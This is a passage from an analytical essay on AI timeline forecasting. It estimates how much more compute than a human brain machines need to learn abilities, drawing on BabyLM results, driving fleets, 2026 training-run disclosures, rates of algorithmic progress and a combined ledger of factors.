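The answers in the first and second rows differ by nearly eight orders of magnitude. Even the lower visual figures probably overstate how much a child has to learn from. A retina keeps sending signals while a child stares at the same wall for ten minutes, and Knoche's correction doesn't remove that kind of repetition. Patel puts a person's sensory experience at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would still leave the model with roughly 100 to 4,000 times as much. Byrnes adds that many leading models train on images as well as text, so a fair count would include those too.

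M doesn't depend on the choice of unit. The brain's 1e15 FLOP/s already includes visual processing, so counting visual input as data makes the brain look less sample-efficient but doesn't increase its total computation.

### People who receive far less

Patel and Byrnes both point out that people blind from birth are as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that require sight, so the amount children see doesn't explain why they learn so well. Byrnes says the same of people who are both deaf and blind, and recalls that vision makes up more than 99% of the brain's sensory data. On that figure, a blind child receives at most 2.4e13 bits by age twelve, about a seventh of the compressed text collection, and so lacks the data advantage that vision gave the child in the table.

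But the 99% figure is uncertain. Byrnes admits to not having checked it, and Knoche guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of the body's position together supply about as much information as vision. If so, a blind child would lose only about half the information. Neither cites a study that would settle this, or one that compares the abilities of blind and sighted people.

Deafblindness is a harsher test, but Helen Keller, the best-known case, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. By then a child has an idea of objects, space and other people, the kinds of knowledge that mattered most in the video game. Keller graduated from college in 1904, so her case shows that a person can build an education on very little further input, but it doesn't show that the early input was unnecessary.

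Patel also argues that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. They probably do miss speech overheard in the background, but a deaf child with fluent signers at home may get as much conversation as a hearing child. A better-supported conclusion is that the volume of sensation can't be what makes people intelligent. A small amount of varied experience, some of which the child chooses by reaching and moving, may teach far more than its size in bits suggests.

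### Language models on a child's ration of words

Researchers can avoid the argument about units by giving a machine the same amount of language as a child gets. Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has invited teams to train language models on no more than 100 million words. In the 2025 round, entrants in the main track could show a model each word about ten times (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

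These models learn grammar surprisingly well. The BLiMP test uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single grammatical point, and a model passes if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. Some of the 2025 entries scored about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that had trained on trillions of tokens, so most of the gap in data disappears for this one skill.

The entries did worse on tests of understanding. On reading and reasoning tasks, they fell short of both people and the large model, even after further training on each task. On a test of everyday knowledge, they scored only a few points above the 50% expected from guessing. Another paper at the same workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker is being unhelpful or irrelevant.

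The most telling failure was in learning a new task from an example in the prompt, as large language models can. The organisers hoped to test the small models this way, but concluded that the models had seen too little text to develop the ability reliably. A child can learn from an example after 100 million words. Earlier work by Olsson and co-workers, which the organisers cite, found that the circuits behind this ability form in language models only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times as many as 100 million words contain.

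Adding images or feedback to training hasn't closed the gap. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no 2025 model that learned from images as well as text beat the organisers' own baselines, and no model that learned by interacting with a teacher model beat the best text-only ones. This is weak evidence against the idea that children learn words easily because they have already seen what the words refer to. Only one team entered the image track, and the image data came in a processed form that may have held its model back. Presenting easy sentences first, the most popular idea in 2025, also helped less than changing the network or its training objective.

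The 2026 round kept the limits on data and added Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that on 6 May the best grammar score in any of the three languages was 80.75%, for English. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) describes an entry trained on structural data before any human language, a direct attempt to supply a head start. The size of that head start is hard to measure because the number of tokens saved depended heavily on when in training the researchers made the comparison.

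The 100 million words of BabyLM text may not match what a child hears. Less than a third of the standard 2025 collection is speech to children, and the rest includes film subtitles, children's books and a simplified Wikipedia. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) finds no agreement on what a realistic collection would contain, and questions whether the tests given to language models measure real knowledge of grammar.

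The organisers chose not to limit computation, partly because they doubted that any entry used more than a child has available. Their own baseline had 120 million parameters and processed about 1.6 billion tokens, which takes 1.2e18 FLOP. A brain performs about 4e23 FLOP by age 13, some 350,000 times as much. This ratio can't be read as an M because the baseline's understanding was poor, but the gap leaves plenty of room for a machine that learns more from each word by using more computation on it.

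### Networks raised on a child's or a chick's views

A similar test with vision gave a more encouraging result for machines. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake trained a network on 61 hours of video and accompanying speech from a camera that one child wore between the ages of six and 25 months. The network then matched a word to the correct one of four pictures about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The recordings covered only about 1% of the child's waking life.

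In 2021, Emin Orhan estimated that a network would need a million years or more of video to recognise objects as well as a person, extrapolating from the amount of video alone. In 2023, he also increased the size of the network and the sharpness of the images, and his estimate fell to 20,000 hours, less than four years of waking life. Both estimates are extrapolations, but much of the gap that seemed to require a better algorithm in 2021 turned out to depend on network size and image quality.

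Newborn chicks allow tighter control, because experimenters can decide everything a chick sees. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Pandey, Wood and Wood describe raising chicks in chambers where the only object appeared on a screen. The chicks learned to recognise it from new angles. The team then built the same chamber in a video game engine, recorded what a chick would see as it moved about, and trained networks on those images. The networks passed the same recognition tests.

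A network without a chick's inherited knowledge therefore needed no more visual experience than the chick did, at least for recognising a single object. Together with the grammar scores, this suggests that the data gap is small for perception and regular patterns, and that most of it is in understanding and in learning new things quickly.

### Learning to drive

Driving is the comparison people reach for most often. A teenager learns in 20 to 30 hours. By mid-2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion with its software supervised by a person. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the comparison looks like this:

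| Fleet | Hours of driving | Relative to 30 hours of lessons | Relative to 16 years of waking life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 220,000 times | 70 times |
| Tesla | 330 million | 11 million times | 3,600 times |

Counting the teenager's earlier life shrinks each gap by three and a half orders of magnitude. Patel counts those years and still finds a difference of three to four orders of magnitude, which fits Tesla's fleet but not Waymo's. Fleet mileage is also a poor measure of training data. A company learns little from another quiet mile of motorway, and it has to drive many miles just to show that its cars are safe. Teenagers can get a licence without driving that far to prove they are safe, and they crash more than experienced drivers do.

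Byrnes accepts that comparing a person's driving lessons with a fleet's mileage is unfair, but says a fair comparison still favours the brain, because no known algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours even after a simulated childhood. He argues that if one existed, somebody would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. He also rejects two other explanations for why nobody has done so, that the network would be too big for a car's computer and that training it would cost too much.

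Knoche thinks the first excuse is good, because a small network needs more data. He expects any ideas still missing to resemble existing methods.

Byrnes has the stronger argument on the narrow point. The size of a car's computer explains why a company wouldn't sell such a system, but not why no laboratory has demonstrated one running in a data centre. However, his argument doesn't establish how much of the teenager's advantage comes from a better algorithm. A machine that had been through a childhood would also start its lessons with the knowledge it had gained there, and nobody has yet given a machine a childhood that matches a person's.

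The mileage doesn't determine M either. A teenager's brain performs about 5e23 FLOP in 16 years. A network with 32 billion parameters, about the most that one of Tesla's current cars could hold, would use the same amount if it learned from all 330 million hours at a little over two tokens a second. A camera feed produces far more tokens than that, so training on all the footage would put M well above 1, while training on a carefully chosen thousandth of it might not.

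### How much is left for the learning algorithm

Machines without prior knowledge need roughly a thousand times as much experience as an adult to learn an unfamiliar game. Hiding visual cues cut the human advantage by about a factor of ten. EMPA and GPT-6 Astra, which had suitable knowledge and a good way of using it, closed the whole gap. Prior knowledge therefore explains at least a factor of ten of the gap, and probably more than a factor of a hundred. Whatever people do better while they learn, such as choosing what to try next, could reasonably account for a remaining factor of up to ten.

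Prior knowledge can't explain why a child needs so little language over a whole childhood, because the child starts without that knowledge. Only inheritance, the senses and the learning algorithm can. In the matched-data tests, the gap between people and networks is near zero for basic object recognition and much of grammar, but 20-fold or more for learning from a single example. It must be larger still for general understanding, since GPT-3 was trained on 1,500 times as much language as a person takes in and understood less. For those last two abilities, a remaining data gap of 10 to 1,000 times seems a fair estimate, though nobody has measured how much of it comes from inheritance and how much from the algorithm.

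Any human advantage that remains after accounting for prior knowledge may come from getting more useful corrections rather than from a better rule for changing connections. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) argues that networks mastered language, images and games through one gradual, error-correcting kind of learning, once researchers found a way to turn each problem into a source of useful corrections. Children may be better than machines at generating their own corrections by asking questions, experimenting and noticing surprises.

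None of this justifies a new multiplier, because the factor of 1 to 100 for what evolution supplies already covers both inborn knowledge and an inherited way of learning. The remaining gap is a reason to set that factor above its central value of 3 for a machine that must learn unfamiliar work from a few examples, and near 1 for a machine that mainly has to see or write grammatically.

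## Check the multiplier against actual training runs

Several developers have trained models with more than 1e24 FLOP, the brain's total over 32 years, so we can now estimate M from training runs as well as from arguments about brains. If a model has some ability after C FLOP of training, a machine needs at most C to learn it, and M for that ability is at most C divided by the brain's total. If the model lacks the ability, M is probably above that ratio for the training methods used that year, though a better method might have succeeded with the same computation.

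### From GPT-3 to the Claude models of 2026

Most AI companies keep their training computation secret for competitive reasons, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that outsiders had generally guessed too high, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This figure includes the computation for reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, as backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

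The table divides training runs by the low, central and high estimates of a brain's lifetime total.

| Training run | FLOP | Relative to 4e21 (low) | Relative to 1e24 (central) | Relative to 1e26 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3e23 | 75 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2e25 | 5,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 1e26 | Under 25,000 | Under 100 | Under 1 |
| A larger Claude model planned for 2027 (a guess) | 1.5e27 | 375,000 | 1,500 | 15 |

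The guess in the last row comes from Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 1e26. Nesov had earlier put the Opus 4 models at about 3e26 operations on 8-bit numbers. Chips perform those faster than 16-bit operations, so two runs with the same FLOP count can differ severalfold in price.

### A separate limit for each ability

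These ratios are values of M only for tasks that both the model and the person can do. Models in 2026 know far more facts than an educated adult and often finish programming tasks that would take a professional a day. But they are much worse than people at learning a trade on the job and retaining it, because their weights normally stay fixed after release and each new professional skill requires a great many expert examples.

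A fair comparison also uses the age at which people typically have the ability. A ten-year-old's brain has performed about 3e23 FLOP and a 22-year-old's about 7e23.

| Ability | Model and its training FLOP | Person | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write grammatical prose | GPT-3, 3e23 | Age 10 | At most 1 |
| Pass university-level exams in many subjects | GPT-4, 2e25 | Age 22 | At most 30 |
| Finish a programming task that takes a professional a day | A 2026 Claude model, under 1e26 | Age 32 | At most 100 |
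| Learn an unfamiliar trade in a few weeks and retain it | None yet at 1e26 | Age 32 | Probably above 100 |

The upper limits are loose because each run also taught the model everything else it knows. For research mathematics, we can't set even a loose limit, because OpenAI says its groundbreaking mathematical results began with one particular model but hasn't published how much computation that model took. The computation in one mathematician's lifetime would also be too small a denominator, as it is for a Go champion.

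Averaging these values would be a mistake, because a model that can transform the economy needs a set of abilities, and the last one it acquires determines the total computation required. A high M for learning on the job could therefore determine the forecast even if M for grammar is low, unless developers can transform the economy with machines that never learn that way.

### How quickly M falls

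All these limits apply to the algorithms of a particular year. Measuring how fast algorithms improve is difficult because benchmarks become too easy as models get better, so researchers rarely test models from different years on the same ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place models and benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty, so they can compare models that have no test in common. They estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

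Other measurements give very different rates. Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown, who found that matching AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019. The 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halves every 2 to 22 months. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer text cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold and newer model designs cut it 3.7-fold, for a combined 44-fold gain.

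| Estimate | Gain per year | An M of 100 after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption in 2020 | 1.3 | 59 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7 | 34 |
| Patel and Han, small language models | 1.9 | 28 |
| *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from Epoch AI's data | 3 | 11 |
| Ho and colleagues, many benchmarks | 6 | 3 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, full range | 1.5 to 64 | 47 to 0.02 |

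Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help large runs more than small ones. In a hypothetical example, one design saves only 10% at 1e20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 1e25. Patel and Han stopped at 1e19, and they say that much of the work on model design went into making huge runs possible, so their rate is probably too low for the frontier. The choice of text could bias it upward, since small models have little capacity and benefit more from careful filtering.

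*&gt;10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the start-up Magic, describes a model that predicts unseen text as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, after training with about a fiftieth of the computation. Its training took half as much computation as GPT-3's, or 0.15 of the central lifetime figure. The reduction varies with the kind of text. Compared with the same DeepSeek model, it is 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on mathematical reasoning, but compared with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, it is only 15-fold on mathematical reasoning. The comparison covers only pretraining, so it doesn't give M for a finished assistant, but it does show how much more a model can learn from GPT-3's amount of computation six years later.

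To compare a 2026 training run with Cotra's starting point, a forecaster has to estimate how much compute the run would have needed with 2020 algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, 1e26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to 7e28 FLOP in 2020, and if it improves sixfold, to 5e30. So if a Claude model implies that M is at most 100 with today's algorithms, it implies that M is at most 70,000 to 5 million with the methods Cotra was writing about, depending on the rate of improvement.

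### Why the 2020 forecast came out late

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* estimates that Cotra's median date for transformative AI, in the 2050s, was about twenty years too late, and attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress. It draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who checked Davidson's 2023 successor model against Epoch AI's records. Cotra and Davidson had predicted spending and chip prices fairly well but had ignored the trend towards longer training runs. Over five years, the difference between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold annual growth compounds to a factor of about 230. Faster algorithms account for a factor of about 65, and extra physical computation for less than 4.

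Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She also lowered the measured rate, because researchers optimise directly for a benchmark like AlexNet's and nobody could yet do that for a transformative model. That adjustment explains less than a third of the shortfall. Even the unadjusted rate was only 1.7-fold a year, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, its median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

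The retrospective essay is less critical of the anchors. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and a forecast that uses only the medium-horizon anchor gives almost the same date. But Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is nearly seven years of growth even at the measured rate, so the essay goes too far in saying that the differences between horizons hardly matter across so many orders of magnitude. A weighted average can also be close to the right date when every one of its components is wrong, so the retrospective doesn't confirm any value of M.

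Growth in effective compute allows one test of the lifetime anchor. Cotra's adjusted median for that anchor is 1e28 FLOP. Starting from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP and growing 10.7-fold a year, effective compute passed that level around the end of 2024, but no model has yet sped up economic growth tenfold. Either M for the methods of 2020 was above 10,000, or gains measured on benchmarks overstate the gains in the abilities that matter. Both explanations are plausible, though Cotra was misled in the opposite direction by relying on the rate for image classifiers.

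### If it were cheap, someone would have done it

Cotra had raised that median from 1e27 to 1e28 on the ground that a company would already have built a transformative model if 1e23 FLOP were enough. How much this argument should move a forecaster depends on whether anyone had tried the right recipe. Let p be the probability a forecaster gives to the cheap outcomes, and q the chance that someone would have succeeded by now if one of them were true. After seeing no success, the probability should be

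$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

With a p of 30%, it falls to 2% if q is 95%, but only to about 26% if q is 20%.

By 2020, very few training runs had reached 1e23 FLOP, and those runs used only a handful of methods, mainly game-playing and next-word prediction. A low q therefore seems right if the question is how little computation any method might need. The value of q was higher for methods people already knew, and Cotra's cut made sense because her model started from those methods and added later progress separately.

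By 2022 some forecasters who had adopted Cotra's timelines no longer accepted the argument. Google's PaLM, a language model trained with about 2.5e24 FLOP, was so capable that they weren't sure a lack of computation was what limited it. They thought a different way of training with the same amount of computation might already have produced a far more capable agent. They also noted that models had begun to learn new tasks from a few examples, which weakened her other reason for giving the lifetime anchor little weight. The second point is less persuasive, because bees can also learn from a few examples, so this ability alone doesn't suggest that a system could transform an economy.

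A model that became good at long tasks after training mostly on short ones would be better evidence for a low M. Cotra's neural-network anchors assume that long tasks need much more training because each lesson takes so long. Models have since progressed from tasks that take a few seconds to tasks that take a day, using far less physical computation than her medium-horizon median of 3e34 FLOP. Faster algorithms explain part of that difference, but even if they improved sixfold a year, the training of a 2026 Claude model counts as only 5e30 FLOP in her terms.

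### Less computation or less data

If models need less computation to reach a given score, they could be learning more from each word, or they could only be using less computation to process each one. Patel and Han's result reflects some of both. If better text and better designs let a compute-optimal model's parameters and training tokens shrink by the same factor, a 44-fold saving in computation means about 6.6 times fewer of each. Models then reach the same score with less text, but the gap between people and language models is a factor of thousands or more.

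Some of that saving also depends on having more text to choose from. The 2019 collection held 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collections start from scrapes of the whole web and keep the pages that a trained classifier predicts will be most useful. The model trains on fewer tokens, but someone has to collect far more text first, and a child has no comparable collection to select from.

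Developers used the efficiency gains to build more capable models instead of shrinking training sets. GPT-3 learned from 1,500 times as much language as a person takes in, and the largest open datasets now hold 200,000 times as much. Patel and Han say that frontier models train on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of data for their size, because a smaller model with more training takes less computation to run. So the data gap between frontier models and people has widened while M for any fixed ability has fallen.

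### What OpenAI's loss curve can and can't show

OpenAI has published a more direct record of how well its models learn from text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding advances in AI, and reports pretraining loss (log-perplexity) on held-out data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and about 0.76 for the model that began the run of mathematical results. Assuming natural logarithms, the models typically assigned probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% to the correct next token.

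*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The curve doesn't show how much computation was used, and a bigger run, better text or a better algorithm can each produce the same drop, so we can't tell from the curve alone whether M has begun to fall much faster.

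The timing may also have a mundane explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Such a backlog can produce a one-time steep drop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and longer tokens are harder to predict, which could have hidden earlier progress. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve.

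The flat part of the curve matters more for M. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 with nearly the same loss, but it could do far more. Kaplan's data show the same pattern. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. These differences came from reinforcement learning, whose effect pretraining loss doesn't measure.

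Reinforcement learning may also have lowered M in jumps. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its own index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, about when reasoning models arrived. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. If each company got a one-time gain from the same new method, these speedups alone are not a reason to expect M to keep falling faster and faster.

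### Computation outside the headline figure

A forecaster who takes M from a training run has to check what the figure includes. GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP was all pretraining. By 2025 some developers were using nearly as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so counting only pretraining would give about half the true M for their models. Anthropic's limit of 1e26 avoids this error.

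Models also learn from text that other models wrote. Nesov suspects that one recent Opus model learned partly from the larger Mythos. Suppose a teacher took 3e26 FLOP to train and its pupil took 5e25. The pupil's training alone used 50 times the lifetime anchor, but nobody could have trained it that way without the teacher, and the two together used 350 times the anchor. If the teacher is also a product in its own right or trains ten pupils, only a share of its compute should count toward each pupil. The computation behind text written by people shouldn't be added, because a child also learns from teachers and books, and the lifetime anchor doesn't include the brains of the people who taught the child or wrote the books.

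Failed experiments could be the largest omission. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. Magic paid about half a million dollars for 1.6e23 FLOP, and at that price a run of 1e26 FLOP would cost around $300 million, or 3% of the quarter's spending. Much of the rest is spent on serving customers. But if a tenth of one year's spending went to experiments that led to a single model, they would add about 1.2e27 FLOP and raise that model's ratio from 100 to 1,300.

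M can cover only the final run, in which case the forecast should compare it with what a developer can spend on a final run. M can also include the experiments, but then the forecast has to compare it with the developer's whole research budget.

### Patel's shorter forecast

In June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel argued that models need thousands to millions of times as much data as people. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics.

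The two positions are compatible, because a model could produce the mathematical results without learning from as few examples as a student does. A computer can check a formal proof, so a developer can let a model attempt a problem an enormous number of times and learn from the attempts that succeed, using computation in place of data supplied by people.

AI research resembles mathematics in this respect, though less closely. A small training run gives a clear score within hours, but the score may not predict what happens at full size, and the large experiments that would settle it are expensive. If machines can do the research anyway, they could improve learning algorithms while still being poor learners themselves, and their work would lower M for slow-feedback skills such as running a business or treating patients. Pachocki considers an avalanche of pretraining advances conceivable as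 soon as 2027. A forecaster who expects one should assume that M will fall faster, but should still base the 2026 value of M on actual training runs.

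## Combine the arguments into one estimate

Training runs put limits on M only for abilities that machines already have. For other adult abilities, a forecaster has to estimate M by combining separate arguments about brains and machines. Each argument gives a factor, and listing the factors makes it easier to see which ones can safely be multiplied.

| Argument | Effect on M | Range | Central value | Confidence |
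|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit assignment: machines have exact gradients | Slightly down | 0.1 to 3 | 0.5 | Moderate |
| Physical limits: scarce energy, noise, few steps in sequence | Either way | 0.5 to 3 | 1 | Low |
| Parameters and data: brains use extra computation because experience is scarce | Down where data are plentiful | 0.04 to 1 | 0.4 | Low |
| Replay during sleep | Either way | 0.5 to 2 | 1 | Moderate |
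| Inherited priors, including inherited ways of learning | Up | 1 to 100 | 3 | Low |

The range for physical limits is a judgement that combines a possible threefold increase from sparse firing with a possible halving from unreliable synapses.

Multiplying the central values gives an M of 0.6. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.001, and multiplying the high ends gives 1,800, but five independent guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) compares such a product to a random walk on a logarithmic scale. If five factors are each wrong by a factor of two, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.6, rather than the 32 that would result if all five were wrong in the same direction.

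To apply this to the ledger, treat each range as having a 90% chance of containing the true value. The standard deviations, in orders of magnitude, then combine as

$$\sigma = \sqrt{0.45^2+0.24^2+0.42^2+0.18^2+0.61^2} \approx 0.92$$

This gives M a 90% range of about 0.02 to 20. Inherited priors account for nearly half of the variance, so better evidence about them would narrow the range most.

### Rows that explain the same gap

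Multiplying the rows together is valid only if no two rows count the same effect. Suppose a machine needs 1,000 times as much language as a child. Under the Chinchilla law, the network's size can explain at most a factor of seven, which leaves a factor of at least 140 for inherited priors and better algorithms. A forecaster who attributes the whole 1,000 to inherited priors, then multiplies by another factor for the machine's smaller size, counts the effect of size twice.

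Credit assignment overlaps with inheritance too. People inherit the brain's learning rule, so if it gets more from each example than backpropagation does, that advantage can raise the first row or the last, but not both. Sparse firing and sleep overlap with the baseline, because the 1e24 FLOP already reflects low firing rates and includes nights. If M comes from a real training run, the run's total already includes the effects of every row.

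Some combinations of values are impossible. In his Open Philanthropy report on takeoff speeds, Davidson estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. His best guess was four orders of magnitude. But that gap can't be larger than the gap between existing training runs and the compute required for AI that can do all cognitive tasks, so a low requirement rules out a large gap. When he sampled the requirement and the gap together, this limit lowered the median gap to about 3.3 orders of magnitude.

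### The ledger and the training runs disagree

The ledger, taken literally, gives a 99% chance that M is below 100. Yet developers have trained models with close to 100 times the computation in the lifetime anchor, and none of them can learn an unfamiliar trade in a few weeks and retain what they learned.

The most likely explanation is that the ledger describes a machine nobody has built yet. Its central factor of 3 for inheritance applies only if researchers find a substitute for what people inherit. A model trained today lacks whatever researchers haven't found, so its factor should be the full penalty, which could be in the hundreds or thousands.

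It's therefore better to keep two distributions. For existing methods, a reasonable 90% range is 100 to 10,000, centred on 1,000. For methods that supply what existing ones lack, the ledger's range of 0.02 to 20 applies.

Averaging the two estimates would hide their disagreement. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* accepts averaging when several methods estimate the same quantity and their errors cancel, as with two ways of measuring how well malaria nets work, but these estimates describe different machines. With equal weights, the combined median is about 50, which is very unlikely under both distributions. Giving existing methods a weight of 30% moves the median to about 2, and a weight of 70% moves it to about 450. The choice between the two estimates therefore matters more than any row of the ledger.

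### Whether learning from less data takes more computation

Knoche and Byrnes both think machines lack something that helps people learn from little data. They disagree about how much computation a machine would need once it had that missing element.

Knoche argues that most known ways of saving data use more computation on each example. A world model must simulate events, an ensemble requires training several networks, and a model that learns from its own practice text must generate that text first. The theoretical extreme is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data and favours the shortest. It can learn from very little data but needs infinite computation. Training on cellular automata first is an exception, since it saved both text and computation. Knoche also doubts that a better optimiser is the missing piece, because researchers have proposed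 replacements for Adam for over a decade and frontier developers still use it widely.

Knoche concludes that closing the gap would probably take more computation than frontier models use now, and that a consumer graphics card would fall short by at least a factor of 1,000. The gaming card in Byrnes's estimate performs about 3e21 FLOP in a year, so M would be at least 3 for a year-long run.

The brain seems to make the same trade-off. It performs 1e15 FLOP for each second of experience, about 300 times as many as GPT-3's training used for each subjective second of text. But the brain also shows that the extra computation need not be very large. A machine that learned from a person's 1e9 seconds and still needed 1e26 FLOP would use 1e17 FLOP on each second, a hundred times the central estimate for the brain. That could happen if engineers' methods are much more wasteful than evolution's, or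 if Dalrymple is right that the brain performs 1e17 FLOP/s.

Byrnes reasons that an algorithm like the brain's, given similar data, should need about as many examples as a brain does. It would then need no more computation than a brain, and much less once programmers found shortcuts. In 2021 he gave at least a 25% chance that industry would be routinely training such systems, for under $10 million each, within ten years of people understanding the algorithm.

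In that argument, he assumes that people will find and understand such an algorithm, but he offered no evidence that they will. If only an automated search could find it, he thinks its computational requirements would be much harder to predict. A low M also doesn't imply that general AI will arrive soon. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that current methods lack something fundamental, and concludes that general AI isn't close because nobody knows how to supply what is missing.

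Extra computation doesn't solve every problem. EfficientZero V2, which plans with a world model, scored 100 on the exploration game Private Eye, where people score about 70,000. But the low score may be due to missing knowledge as much as to a missing algorithm.

Byrnes's driving example would make a good test. Researchers could train a general learner in simulated worlds, then give it 30 hours of driving, running it in a data centre so that the size of a car's computer doesn't limit it. By the time a teenager learns to drive, their brain has performed about 5e23 FLOP. If the machine learned to drive with a tenth of that total, Byrnes would be right that one algorithm can save both data and computation. If it needed a hundred times that total, Knoche would be right about the computation required. If it failed at every size anyone tried, existing methods would have no M for this ability.

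Smaller experiments can help if researchers report the savings in both data and computation. A method that cut both tenfold, and kept doing so in larger models, would support Byrnes's position. Cellular automata gave a 1.6-fold saving. Ensembles saved text but used more computation, which supports Knoche's position.

For now, Knoche has the better case about the next few years, because nearly all the large data savings researchers have measured took extra computation. But a brain already learns from little data with about 1e24 FLOP, so Byrnes is more convincing about the lowest attainable M.

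### Three multipliers from stated inputs

The table calculates M under three sets of assumptions. It also adds a row for software shortcuts, such as replacing a ring of neurons with one line of code. The ledger omits these shortcuts because nobody knows how to implement them yet.

| Input | Existing methods, scaled up | A substitute for what people inherit | A new algorithm written for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
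| Credit assignment | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Physical limits | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Parameters and data | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Replay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inherited priors | 300 | 3 | 1 |
| Software shortcuts | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| M | 900 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Training FLOP | 9e26 | 6e23 | 1e22 |

The estimate of 900 means that the machine needs 300 times a person's experience and uses three times the brain's computation on each second of it. The factor of 300 falls within the remaining data gap of 10 to 1,000 for general understanding and learning from few examples. The estimate assumes that the brain's gradients are as good as a machine's, that the machine computes densely where a brain would fire sparsely, and that examples of professional work are scarce, so the machine gains nothing from plentiful data.

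The estimate of 0.6 uses the ledger's central values. It suits a forecaster who expects researchers to find a good substitute for what people inherit, using the equivalent of about two extra training runs.

The estimate of 0.01 matches the M that Byrnes's figures imply, but the reasoning is different. Exact gradients and plentiful data together reduce M by a factor of 10, and shortcuts reduce it by another factor of 10. If the shortcuts don't exist, M would be 0.1. The most fragile input is the inherited factor of 1, which assumes that developers can copy everything useful that a child is born with.

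### From orders of magnitude to years

If effective compute grows g-fold a year, changing M from one value to another moves the forecast date by

$$\text{years} = \frac{\log_{10}(M_1/M_2)}{\log_{10} g}$$

| Difference in M | 3.6-fold growth (Cotra's forecast) | 7.5-fold growth | 10.7-fold growth (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 1.8 years | 1.1 years | 1.0 year |
| 3 orders of magnitude | 5.4 years | 3.4 years | 2.9 years |
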